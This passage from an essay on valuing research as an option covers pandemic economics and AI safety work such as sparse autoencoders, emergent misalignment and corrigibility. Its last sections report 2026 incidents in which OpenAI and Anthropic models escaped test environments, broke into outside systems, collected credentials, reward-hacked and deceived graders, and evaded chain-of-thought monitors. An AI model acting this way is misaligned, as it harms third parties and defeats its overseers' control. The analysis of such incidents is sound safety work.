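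Heavy tails also make it hard to price research as an option. The standard formula for pricing financial options assumes that returns have a finite variance, but a Pareto distribution with *μ* below 2 has no finite variance. Sornette and Zajdenweber like the comparison between research and options, but conclude that this formula fails for research. Even if the reasoning about options is sound, the standard formula therefore can't be used to calculate the premium for a broad research portfolio.

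A simpler example shows how little a run of failures reveals. Suppose each project costs 1 and has a 1 percent chance of returning 200, so that it returns twice its cost on average. The probability that 100 projects all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. That probability falls to 5 percent only after about 300 projects, and until then it is hard to distinguish this excellent programme from a worthless one.

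A single success is nearly as uninformative. One widely used treatment among 101 promising findings is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 19. Any estimate of the average return also depends on the value of that treatment, which is uncertain too. PCR proves that undirected research can produce enormous benefits, but we can't infer from it how many projects like Brock's a society must fund to get another success like it.

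A funder could abuse this reasoning to excuse any programme that has achieved nothing. When successes are rare, failure is only weak evidence that the research was poor, and it is no evidence that the research was good. Evaluators can get around this problem by measuring a result that happens often enough to average, as the 2019 study did with patents. The drawback is that a patent on a minor change to a tablet then counts as much as the patent on Gleevec.

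## What the cases share and what earlier knowledge is worth

Famous successes can show what kind of research helped in an emergency, how long it took to become useful and how much difference it made, but not how often research helps in emergencies.

| Discovery | Purpose at funding | Years until emergency use | What else the response needed | Difference it probably made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium behind Taq polymerase (1966) | Undirected | About 20 for AIDS, 54 for COVID-19 | PCR itself, machines, a test for each virus | Moderate for AIDS, slight for COVID-19 |
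| T7 RNA polymerase (1970) | Largely undirected | 50 | Modified nucleosides, lipid nanoparticles, factories | Slight, since a similar enzyme existed |
| Modified nucleosides (2005) | Use-inspired (HIV vaccine) | 15 | Lipid nanoparticles, large trials, factories | Moderate: equally good mRNA vaccines perhaps a year or more sooner |
| Stabilized spike (2016) | Use-inspired to mission-directed (coronavirus vaccines) | About 4 | A means of delivery, large trials, factories | Slight for each person, but across hundreds of millions |
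| Methods for finding retroviruses (1970 and 1976) | Use-inspired and mission-directed (cancer) | 13 and 7 | Patients' cells, a steady supply of virus for blood tests | Large: HIV found several years sooner |
| AZT (1964) | Mission-directed (cancer drug) | 21 | Identification of HIV, trials, other drugs to combine it with | Slight: a similar drug was a year or two away |

The last column contains estimates, and the evidence for all of them is indirect.

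Only the two enzymes came from undirected research, and companies with practical aims turned both into products. The other discoveries came from people working on cancer, HIV or coronaviruses, who also relied on undirected work such as the catalogue of modified nucleosides. The classification therefore depends partly on how far back one looks, but none of the six was undirected from the first grant to the emergency.

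The table also shows that a long lead can make a discovery less important to a particular emergency. Suppose a discovery is ready for use *s* years before the emergency, and that without the original research somebody else would have had it ready *d* years later. The response then loses

max(0, *d* − *s*)

years. For Taq and COVID-19, *s* is more than 30, so the loss is zero even if *d* is ten. For Gallo's methods and AIDS, *s* is only about two, so a five-year setback would have delayed the search for HIV by about three years.

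Undirected research often takes decades to find a use, and in that time somebody else may well make the same discovery, which is a problem for advocates of such research. But a whole field is much harder to replace than a single grant, as with the T7 enzyme, so estimating a field's value by imagining its grants removed one at a time can greatly understate it.

Scientists were already using most of these discoveries before the emergencies, though not AZT or the stabilized spike. Ordinary use kept suppliers in business and staff trained, so being ready for an emergency cost almost nothing extra. This is a reason to favour research that is also useful in normal times.

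Every response also needed heavy spending once the emergency came. The US spent about 94 times as much on mRNA vaccines during the pandemic as before it, and NIH spending on AIDS rose more than 200-fold from 1982 to 1990. Countries that could not pay the exercise cost had to wait. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues report that fewer than 8 percent of people in Africa had received a COVID-19 vaccine nine months after regulators approved the first ones. They attribute much of this gap to a shortage of supply.

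### What pandemics cost on average

The value of the time that research saves depends on how often pandemics occur and how much harm they do. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) estimated both in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They used other researchers' record of 476 epidemics since 1600 to estimate how common large epidemics are compared with small ones, and the last 20 years of that record to estimate how often epidemics of any size now occur. Together, these estimates imply about a 1 percent chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19.

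The three economists valued each death at 1.3 million dollars and added lost economic output and the future earnings that children lose when schools close. The total comes to 712 billion dollars a year, 73 percent of it from deaths.

That figure is a level annual equivalent of losses that grow as incomes rise. If *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future losses count for less, and *g* is the growth rate of income per person, then

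annual equivalent = expected loss today × *r* / (*r* − *g*)

With *r* at 4 percent and *g* at 1.6 percent, the expected loss today is about 427 billion dollars. The results range from 356 billion, if pandemics are half as frequent, to 2.1 trillion, if the discount rate is lowered to 2 percent. The highest result assumes no more deaths than the central estimate.

The worst pandemics also have a large influence on the average. Past epidemics fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.7. A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, so the estimate depends on the worst event one allows for. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan cap severity at 100 million deaths, a high estimate for the 1918 influenza. If human extinction is the only limit, the annual figure rises to 1.5 trillion dollars.

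The central figure of 712 billion dollars implies about 240,000 deaths in an average year. Other estimates are much higher. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite a model by Madhav and colleagues in which respiratory pandemics alone kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, and an older estimate of 720,000 deaths a year from influenza. By comparison, 700 billion dollars a year is a cautious starting point.

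### Factories and research

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used their estimate to assess spare capacity for making vaccines. Their programme would cost 60 billion dollars up front and 5 billion a year afterwards. It would let the world vaccinate 70 percent of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for a pandemic before building capacity. The expected net gain is more than 500 billion dollars, even counting only the next pandemic.

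This is not an estimate of the return on research. About two years passed between the detection of COVID-19 and the production of enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world, and expanding production after approval took most of that time. If factory capacity is the bottleneck, a vaccine designed a month earlier may just wait longer for a production line.

Even so, earlier research is part of why design took so little of the two years. Agarwal and Gaule (2022) point out in *What Drives Innovation?* that the fastest vaccine developed before COVID-19, for mumps, took four years. The first doses are also the most valuable. In the model behind the factory estimate, vaccinating the 13 percent of people at highest risk removes about 40 percent of the harm. Research that makes those doses available sooner is therefore worth a good deal, even if mass production remains slow.

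Research can also improve a vaccine without making it arrive sooner. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite an analysis in which a 70 percent effective COVID-19 vaccine was worth as much as a 95 percent effective one available two months later. By that estimate, a modest gain in efficacy from the stabilized spike would justify a delay of some weeks, but not a year.

According to the same chapter, the large benefits of speed should carry over from factories to research, but the estimate for research was still unfinished.

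### A worked valuation

Suppose a research programme has a 10 percent chance of producing something that would cut pandemic losses by 5 percent. With expected losses of 700 billion dollars a year, it is worth

0.10 × 0.05 × 700 billion = 3.5 billion dollars a year

for as long as the knowledge stays usable. If that were forever, the total value today would be 87.5 billion dollars at a discount rate of 4 percent.

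The factory programme would finish vaccination seven months sooner in the next pandemic, preventing losses of 539 billion dollars, or about 6.4 percent of the pandemic's expected cost of 8.4 trillion. At that rate, each month saved cuts the cost by a little under 1 percent, so a 5 percent cut requires a gain of five or six months. Modified nucleosides may have saved that much time during COVID-19, but the stabilized spike alone probably did not.

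The next table changes one assumption at a time, then several together.

| Assumption | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Central case | 3.5 |
| Pandemics half as frequent | 1.8 |
| Discount rate of 2 percent | 10.5 |
| 1 percent chance of success | 0.35 |
| Losses cut by 1 percent, or about a month gained | 0.7 |
| Even chance that somebody else would have supplied the same thing in time | 1.8 |
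| Only benefits to the United States counted | 0.4 |
| Pandemics half as frequent, 1 percent chance of success, 1 percent cut and an even chance of a substitute | 0.02 |

The pessimistic combination in the bottom row is worth about 18 million dollars a year, roughly a two-hundredth of the central case, although no single assumption in it is extreme. The figure for the United States assumes that it receives 12 percent of the world's gain, which is roughly the ratio of its gain from running its own factory programme to the gain from a global one. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will therefore spend too little on research that helps everyone. Companies have even less reason to fund this research. COVID-19 vaccines sold for 6 to 40 dollars, while the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about 5,800 dollars to society in early 2021.

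Two further corrections reduce the value. The 5 percent must be net of the exercise cost, and the estimate must account for the fact that knowledge takes time to produce and may expire. If the research takes ten years and its results stay useful for the next twenty, the total value in the central case falls from $87.5 billion to about $26 billion.

The chance of success is the hardest assumption to defend. Ten percent might be reasonable for a large programme on a dangerous family of viruses, but it would be far too high for one grant to study hot springs. A single grant, though, costs much less. The HIV grant behind the 2005 experiment on modified nucleosides would have cost about 2 million dollars over five years at its 2003 rate. With the same ten-year wait and twenty-year life, a grant of that size would pay for itself if it had about one chance in 130,000 of bringing about the 5 percent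 cut. Nobody can tell whether a typical undirected grant has a chance that high.

A whole budget is easier to judge. A funder that spent 20 billion dollars a year on 10,000 such grants would need one success of that size about every 13 years to recover its money from pandemics alone. The cases include perhaps two candidates since 1970, the methods for finding retroviruses and the modified nucleosides. Both came out of worldwide research, which now costs far more than 20 billion dollars a year, and neither came from an undirected grant. This count leaves out smaller contributions missing from the histories, and AIDS and COVID-19 were not average pandemics. Still, it suggests that emergencies alone probably cannot justify the whole budget for basic research, and that much of the return has to come from ordinary medicine and industry.

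### Can a crisis produce its own research?

Early research would be worth much less if scientists could do the same work once a crisis began, and they responded to COVID-19 remarkably fast. Agarwal and Gaule compared the number of COVID-19 drug and vaccine trials with the number expected for a disease of its size. Across 75 other diseases, a 1 percent larger potential market, measured by deaths weighted by national income, was associated with only 0.43 percent more trials. On the assumption that COVID-19 would have killed about 30 million people if left unchecked, this relationship predicts 150 trials in 2020, but researchers started 1,433. Under other assumptions, the actual number was 4 to 26 times the expected number.

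COVID-19 trials displaced few trials for other diseases. The total number of new trials rose by 38 percent in 2020, and Agarwal and Gaule estimate in a summary of their work that trials for other diseases fell by less than 2 percent. Public research institutions ran 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials, so the response did not depend mainly on the prospect of profit.

Scientists outside clinical medicine changed direction as well. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites an analysis by Hill and colleagues in which roughly 5 percent of new papers published after May 2020 were about COVID-19. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* describes a survey in which about a third of scientists said they had worked on COVID-19 in 2020.

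This evidence weakens the claim that a society must do all its research in advance. Funders can reasonably leave trials, and much of the work specific to one virus, until a crisis begins. But researchers need something to test in those trials, and dexamethasone, which cut deaths in the RECOVERY trial, was an old drug. Agarwal and Gaule note that many developers who entered the vaccine race early had already worked on vaccines for Ebola or SARS. They also acknowledge that they focused more on the number of trials than on their quality.

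Scientists also find it hard to change subject. Hill and colleagues found a "pivot penalty": the further a scientist's work moves from their earlier research, the less impact it has. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of a later version of their paper, praises the data but says the authors should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. Those benefits could be large in an emergency, when even an ordinary paper on the right subject may be useful.

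The surge may also have reduced the stock of knowledge for later emergencies. The share of surveyed scientists who started no new projects rose from 9 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2020. Scientists who worked on COVID-19 reported almost no change, so the drop in new projects was concentrated among the rest. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* reports that about 1,200 clinical trials had been suspended by July 2020. Lockdowns caused some of this disruption, so the move to COVID-19 research does not explain all of it.

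Earlier knowledge and crisis research are therefore partly substitutes and partly complements. A strong surge in crisis research makes an earlier finding less valuable if a crisis team could quickly reproduce it, as with a replacement for AZT, but more valuable if the team needs it before starting, because more people can build on it at once. The COVID-19 effort, which started with better knowledge, produced vaccines within a year, whereas AIDS research took about 15 years to produce durable treatment. This comparison is only suggestive, because HIV is also a much harder virus to control.

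### Research that creates emergencies

A more serious objection is that basic research may make emergencies more likely, because the same progress that raises incomes and improves health could let small groups engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. That estimate covers all gains in income and health, most of which have nothing to do with emergencies.

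To compare the benefits with this danger, the report asks what would happen if all science stopped for a year. People would be slightly poorer and less healthy in future, but the danger would also arrive a year later. In a simplified version, a parent thinks about a child and a grandchild. A year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger, and if the child dies, the grandchild will never be born. Only the grandchild gets the benefits. Let *d* be the added chance of dying in a year, *U* the value of a lifetime, and *x* and *y* the proportional gains from higher income and better health. The parent should want science to continue if

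2*dU* < (*x* + *y*)*U*

Clancy puts *x* at 0.125 percent and *y* at 0.261 percent, so the break-even danger is about 0.19 percent a year. In fuller models, it is between about 0.12 and 0.15 percent. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk imply a danger of only 0.002 to 0.04 percent, so science clearly does more good than harm if one counts only deaths in disasters that civilization survives.

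Extinction changes the result, because it would also destroy everything later generations might have had. The tournament brought together experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting short-term events. Their answers imply very different risks of extinction from engineered pandemics.

| Forecasts used | Annual risk of extinction | Faster science does harm if the long-run future is worth more than |
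|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.023% | 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare |
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 20,000 to 100,000 years |

Many people would value the future at more than a few centuries like the present one, so they should not want science to go faster if the experts' forecasts are right. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' lower figures. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. In an older exercise, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and there was apparently one.

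These grounds for a preference are reasonable but weak. One attack is little evidence of how likely extinction is, and only 14 of the tournament's experts specialized in biosecurity. The tournament also took place in 2022, before much of the recent progress in AI, which Clancy expects to make engineering a virus easier.

Science may also provide the defence against the dangers it creates. If the dangerous discoveries have already been made, slowing research only delays vaccines and treatments. If they have not, general scientific progress may not provide enough protection. Clancy calculates that a programme that speeds up science by a year would have to cut the annual risk of extinction by about 2 percent to make up for bringing the danger forward. An ordinary year of science reduces mortality by only about 0.26 percent.

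A funder can try to improve on general progress by choosing defensive work and avoiding dangerous experiments. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann thought useful techniques might be kept separate from harmful ones for a few years, but he doubted the separation could last. The margin for error in the worked valuation is small. A 10 percent chance of cutting pandemic losses by 5 percent is worth half a percent of expected losses, so a programme that also raised expected losses by half a percent would be worth nothing. Research on broad vaccines and antiviral drugs is much less likely to cause that much harm than research on what makes a virus more deadly.

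## Two AI safety programmes begun before they were needed

Some researchers began preparing for dangerous AI long before any AI system could do serious damage, so the four questions asked of vaccines and AIDS drugs apply to their work too. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, which learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of ideal agents, where an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. Both contribute to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In 2026, models built by OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, broke into other organizations' computers during tests, and the companies suddenly needed any help earlier research could give.

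### Sparse autoencoders

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers encode the information the model has computed from the text so far, but a single number rarely has only one meaning. Anthropic's researchers found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern spread across many neurons.

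A way to separate these patterns came from the study of vision. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why many cells in the brain's primary visual area respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They suspected that the brain describes each scene with as few active cells as possible. To test this, they had a computer learn a set of basic patterns that it could combine to rebuild small patches of nature photographs, with a penalty for using many at once. The computer learned short edges at various angles, much like those the brain's cells respond to. The US National Institute of Mental Health supported the work, which had nothing to do with making AI safe.

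A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a language model's activations.

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives a list of numbers, *x*.
2. An encoder converts *x* into a much longer list, *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, in which no number is negative and most should be zero. Each position in this list is a feature.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild *x* from the active features. Each feature has a direction *d*ᵢ, and the reconstruction is *x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ, where *c* is a constant.
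4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following total as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ)

5. Researchers read the passages on which each feature is most active and try to give it a label.
6. To test whether a feature affects behaviour, they add a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model is writing. This is called steering.

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the other term penalizes heavy use of features. λ sets the balance between them. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise shrinking every *f* and lengthening every *d* could lower the second penalty without changing the reconstruction.

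Two groups published this method for language models in 2023. One, at Anthropic, split a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny model into about 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A year later Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from a commercial model, and OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. The companies wanted to understand their models partly to make them safe, so this stage was use-inspired.

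Only the vision research comes close to undirected work, and it was probably replaceable. In the same decade, statisticians and engineers developed other ways of describing data with a few active components. AI researchers did not need such a method until more than 25 years later, so one of these would almost certainly have reached them instead.

### A problem nobody had planned for

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, briefly training it further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

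In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect did not depend on code. Wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects also made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, had the same effect. A score conveys very little information, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

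To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They measured how much each feature's average activity on 44 test questions changed after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the original model with each of these, limiting the strength so that no more than a tenth of its answers became incoherent, and chose the ten that produced the most misalignment for closer study.

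The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the group named it the "toxic persona". Several others represented sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona's direction made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give such advice and do other bad things as well.

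The feature was also a sensitive warning sign. Its activity distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the 6,000 training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the behavioural test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature's activity also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive.

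The remedy did not depend on the autoencoder. About 120 examples of secure code cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it easily, and were comparing a model before and after brief training. They also searched for suspicious features using only the training data, without the test questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most, but someone would have had to recognize that they were the important ones. Even after finding the features, the group could not fully explain how they combined to produce behaviour.

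Without sparse autoencoders, researchers would probably have reached much the same explanation soon afterwards. In 2025 another group used a comparison of averages to show that separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction in their activations. References to a "bad boy" persona had also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned models. The autoencoder let OpenAI work faster and provided readable labels that suggested what to test next.

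Later work has strengthened the explanation. Most studies found the persona by examining models that were already misaligned, which makes it hard to tell whether the persona causes the misalignment or only describes it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) isolates the persona before any misaligned version of the model exists, and compares its effects with those of random controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the approach to the training data behind the misalignment.

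### Full understanding or practical tools

OpenAI's result appeared during a dispute over what interpretability should try to achieve. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. In April Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan for AI and said that his company wanted it to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

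The team had tried to use autoencoder features to detect users' harmful requests and compared them with a linear probe, a much simpler detector. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data, where the autoencoder-based detectors did clearly worse.

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and others on the team argued for what they called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers pick a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and check their progress on a task with a measurable result. They said that complete reverse engineering had gone more slowly than they had hoped and that partial understanding was already useful. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, defended the more ambitious goal that same month. He argued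 that a tool that passes today's tests may fail on a later model for reasons nobody can see, while understanding the mechanism gives some basis for predicting when the tool will work. In recent work that supported his case, researchers had traced the complete mechanism behind simple tasks in small models trained to have very few connections.

The disagreement is partly about which dangers matter most. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so it suits dangers people have already recognized. An autoencoder does not need labels, and emergent misalignment is the best evidence that this can help with a danger nobody foresaw. But a list of ten features falls far short of a full understanding of GPT-4o, so the case supports exploratory tools more than it supports the complete reverse engineering that Gao wants.

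Particular findings also go out of date quickly. An autoencoder trained on one model generally does not work on its successor, so researchers must train and label a new one. The method and researchers' skill in using it stay useful much longer. Full understanding would be most useful against unforeseen dangers, but only if researchers reach it while the models it explains are still in use, or if it explains principles that later models share.

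### A theory of ideal agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, started much earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000, under another name, to build advanced AI, but Yudkowsky soon concluded that such a system would be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to control its goals. Private donors paid for the research. It was use-inspired, because MIRI studied basic questions about reasoning and choice in the hope that the answers might prevent a catastrophe. Graham's group had also prepared for a danger it could name, but it had real coronaviruses to study, while MIRI was preparing for a machine that did not exist.

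Its work on corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, gives an idea of the approach. Suppose a machine is built to maximize *U*, a score for doing its job, until somebody presses a shutdown button, and after that to maximize *S*, a score for shutting down safely. If it expects a higher score from *U*, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects a higher score from *S*, it has a reason to get the button pressed. One proposed solution replaces the score after a press with

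*S* + E[*U* | not pressed] − E[*S* | pressed]

The machine now scores the same on average whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by interfering. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, or by putting one in any new machine it builds. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues described these difficulties in 2015 and left the problem unsolved.

The institute's best-known theorem concerns logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure whose probabilities improve over time, in the sense that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against them while risking only a limited amount. The procedure is far too slow for practical use. The institute also worked on decision theory, including how an agent should act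 when others can predict its choices.

Meanwhile, the most capable AI systems came from training very large neural networks. Nobody writes down the goals of such a network as a formula, so an engineer can't use a theorem about an agent that maximizes *U* to make a network maximize *U*, or to check whether it does. Yudkowsky came to believe that dangerous AI would arrive too soon for agent foundations to make much difference. In January 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year. In the terms of the earlier example, the institute's leaders thought the option would expire before anyone could exercise it, though they had not decided that the questions were unimportant.

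### Manheim's defence

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2023 that it was too early to give up on the theory, partly because researchers working on the safety of real models often study problems that theorists identified years earlier.

The unexpected discovery of emergent misalignment two years later can be traced to earlier theoretical work. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, with MIRI's support, described how a trained network might acquire a goal of its own and behave well only while being tested. Hubinger later led an experiment at Anthropic, published in 2024, testing whether safety training would remove deliberately hidden bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code under certain conditions. According to Wang and colleagues, Betley's group, which discovered emergent misalignment, made its 6,000 examples of insecure code from that experiment's data. The theory's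 contribution was small, though, because anyone with access to a language model could have produced insecure code in a few days.

Manheim also pointed out that nobody knows how much time is left, and that governments might slow AI development. With more time, fundamental theory has a better chance of helping. He added that a short deadline makes every approach less likely to succeed. That is true, but a short deadline hurts a programme that needs decades much more than one that needs months.

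He was more persuasive about what might happen after an initial success. Practical methods, together with laws and human oversight, might keep systems of roughly human ability under control for a decade or two. Much more capable systems could then defeat those methods. On this view, agent foundations prepares for a later emergency, and practical research gives researchers time to finish it. The argument depends on the practical methods working that long, and on the theory eventually applying to whatever kind of system people build.

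Manheim argued that funding mathematicians would take little away from more urgent work, because research on language models was no longer badly short of money and many mathematicians would not be equally good at machine learning. He also thought the theory was unlikely to help anyone build more powerful AI. One reader disagreed, and had kept several ideas private for more than a year because they seemed useful for building it. Theories of planning and decision-making can describe how to make a better planner as well as a safer one. Manheim doubted that AI able to do this mathematics would solve the problem, since it could speed up AI development just as much.

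### What the companies used in 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they exchanged information without permission, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research network. Their main aim was to find answers to the test.

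Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library and used a security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database.

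The companies' accounts give a fairly clear picture of which ideas and methods they turned to.

| Idea or method | Origin | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | AI research, from at least 2016 | A main part of OpenAI's explanation |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Reasoning models and recent safety research | Central to both investigations |
| Detectors of a model's internal activity | Interpretability | First stage of OpenAI's new monitoring |
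| Translating activations into words | Interpretability | Weak supporting evidence at Anthropic |
| Safety cases | Aviation, nuclear power and similar industries | A model for OpenAI's rules on training |
| Agent foundations | MIRI | Not among the methods of either investigation |

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with a decade-old experiment in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. The 2026 test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it had studied reward hacking extensively and fixed the vast majority of the cases it had seen. It also found that training had rewarded some successful cheating,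 which may have taught the models to attempt more of it. Earlier research therefore helped diagnose the problem but had not prevented it.

A more recent warning came in November 2025, when Anthropic published a paper about an experimental model trained in real coding environments. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. OpenAI's 2025 work on emergent misalignment had also linked cheating on programming tasks to deception. Even so, OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security failure and only later concluded that misaligned ways of solving hard tasks had driven it, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

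Both investigations relied heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI used automated reviewers to search millions of records, and found the models "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. Earlier safety research may have helped to keep that evidence available. In 2025 OpenAI had found that punishing a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave, and it advised against such training. If developers had used it, the records might have been much less informative.

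The chain of thought can still mislead. In July, Anthropic took Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation at face value. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

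Interpretability might have helped most here, by showing whether the model's activations indicated doubt about its statements. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in a paragraph of ordinary text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the description suggested that the environment was real. According to a second tool, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" were slightly more prominent in the activations when the model described its environment as simulated (11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a control). Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, because the descriptions can be invented and the second tool only scores single words. It trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions more, since researchers have the most experience interpreting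 them.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A better tool for reading activations would have helped only if somebody had thought to use it in such a situation, or had run it all the time.

OpenAI now runs one kind of interpretability tool continuously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes monitoring that starts with detectors of a model's internal activity, which check every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated reviewers. The post does not mention sparse autoencoders, and these detectors are closer to the practical tools that Nanda's team favours. Exercising the option takes substantial computing power, since monitoring adds roughly 20 percent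 to what is needed to run the models being watched. In an earlier check, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, and new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system the company has added, which blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

The companies also needed time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It was responding to the incident and to signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI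 risk*. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools and had concluded that isolation alone could not contain such models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Some of the response came from outside AI research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the idea of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI regards safety cases for AI as a goal to work towards, because new abilities make AI models harder to predict than aircraft.

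Agent foundations had anticipated some of the behaviour. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would tend to seek resources and access, because these help with almost any goal, and MIRI researchers later put the argument into mathematical form. OpenAI reports that some of its models stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This closely matches the prediction, but the investigators found the behaviour by reading records, which they could have done without the theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. If that criticism is right, better isolation and monitoring will not be enough, and there is more reason to keep some theorists at work, though nobody has yet shown that agent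 foundations can supply what is missing.

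## Can AI safety research be funded as an option?

Supporters of AI safety research often argue for it the way Bush argued for basic science, as a small expense now against a harm that could be enormous. In principle, AI fits Fisher's conditions for option value well, because experts disagree widely about the danger, a loss of control might be permanent, and every new model provides more information.

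But nearly all the evidence for this kind of argument comes from medicine, and AI differs in ways that change the option's value.

### How long the option lasts

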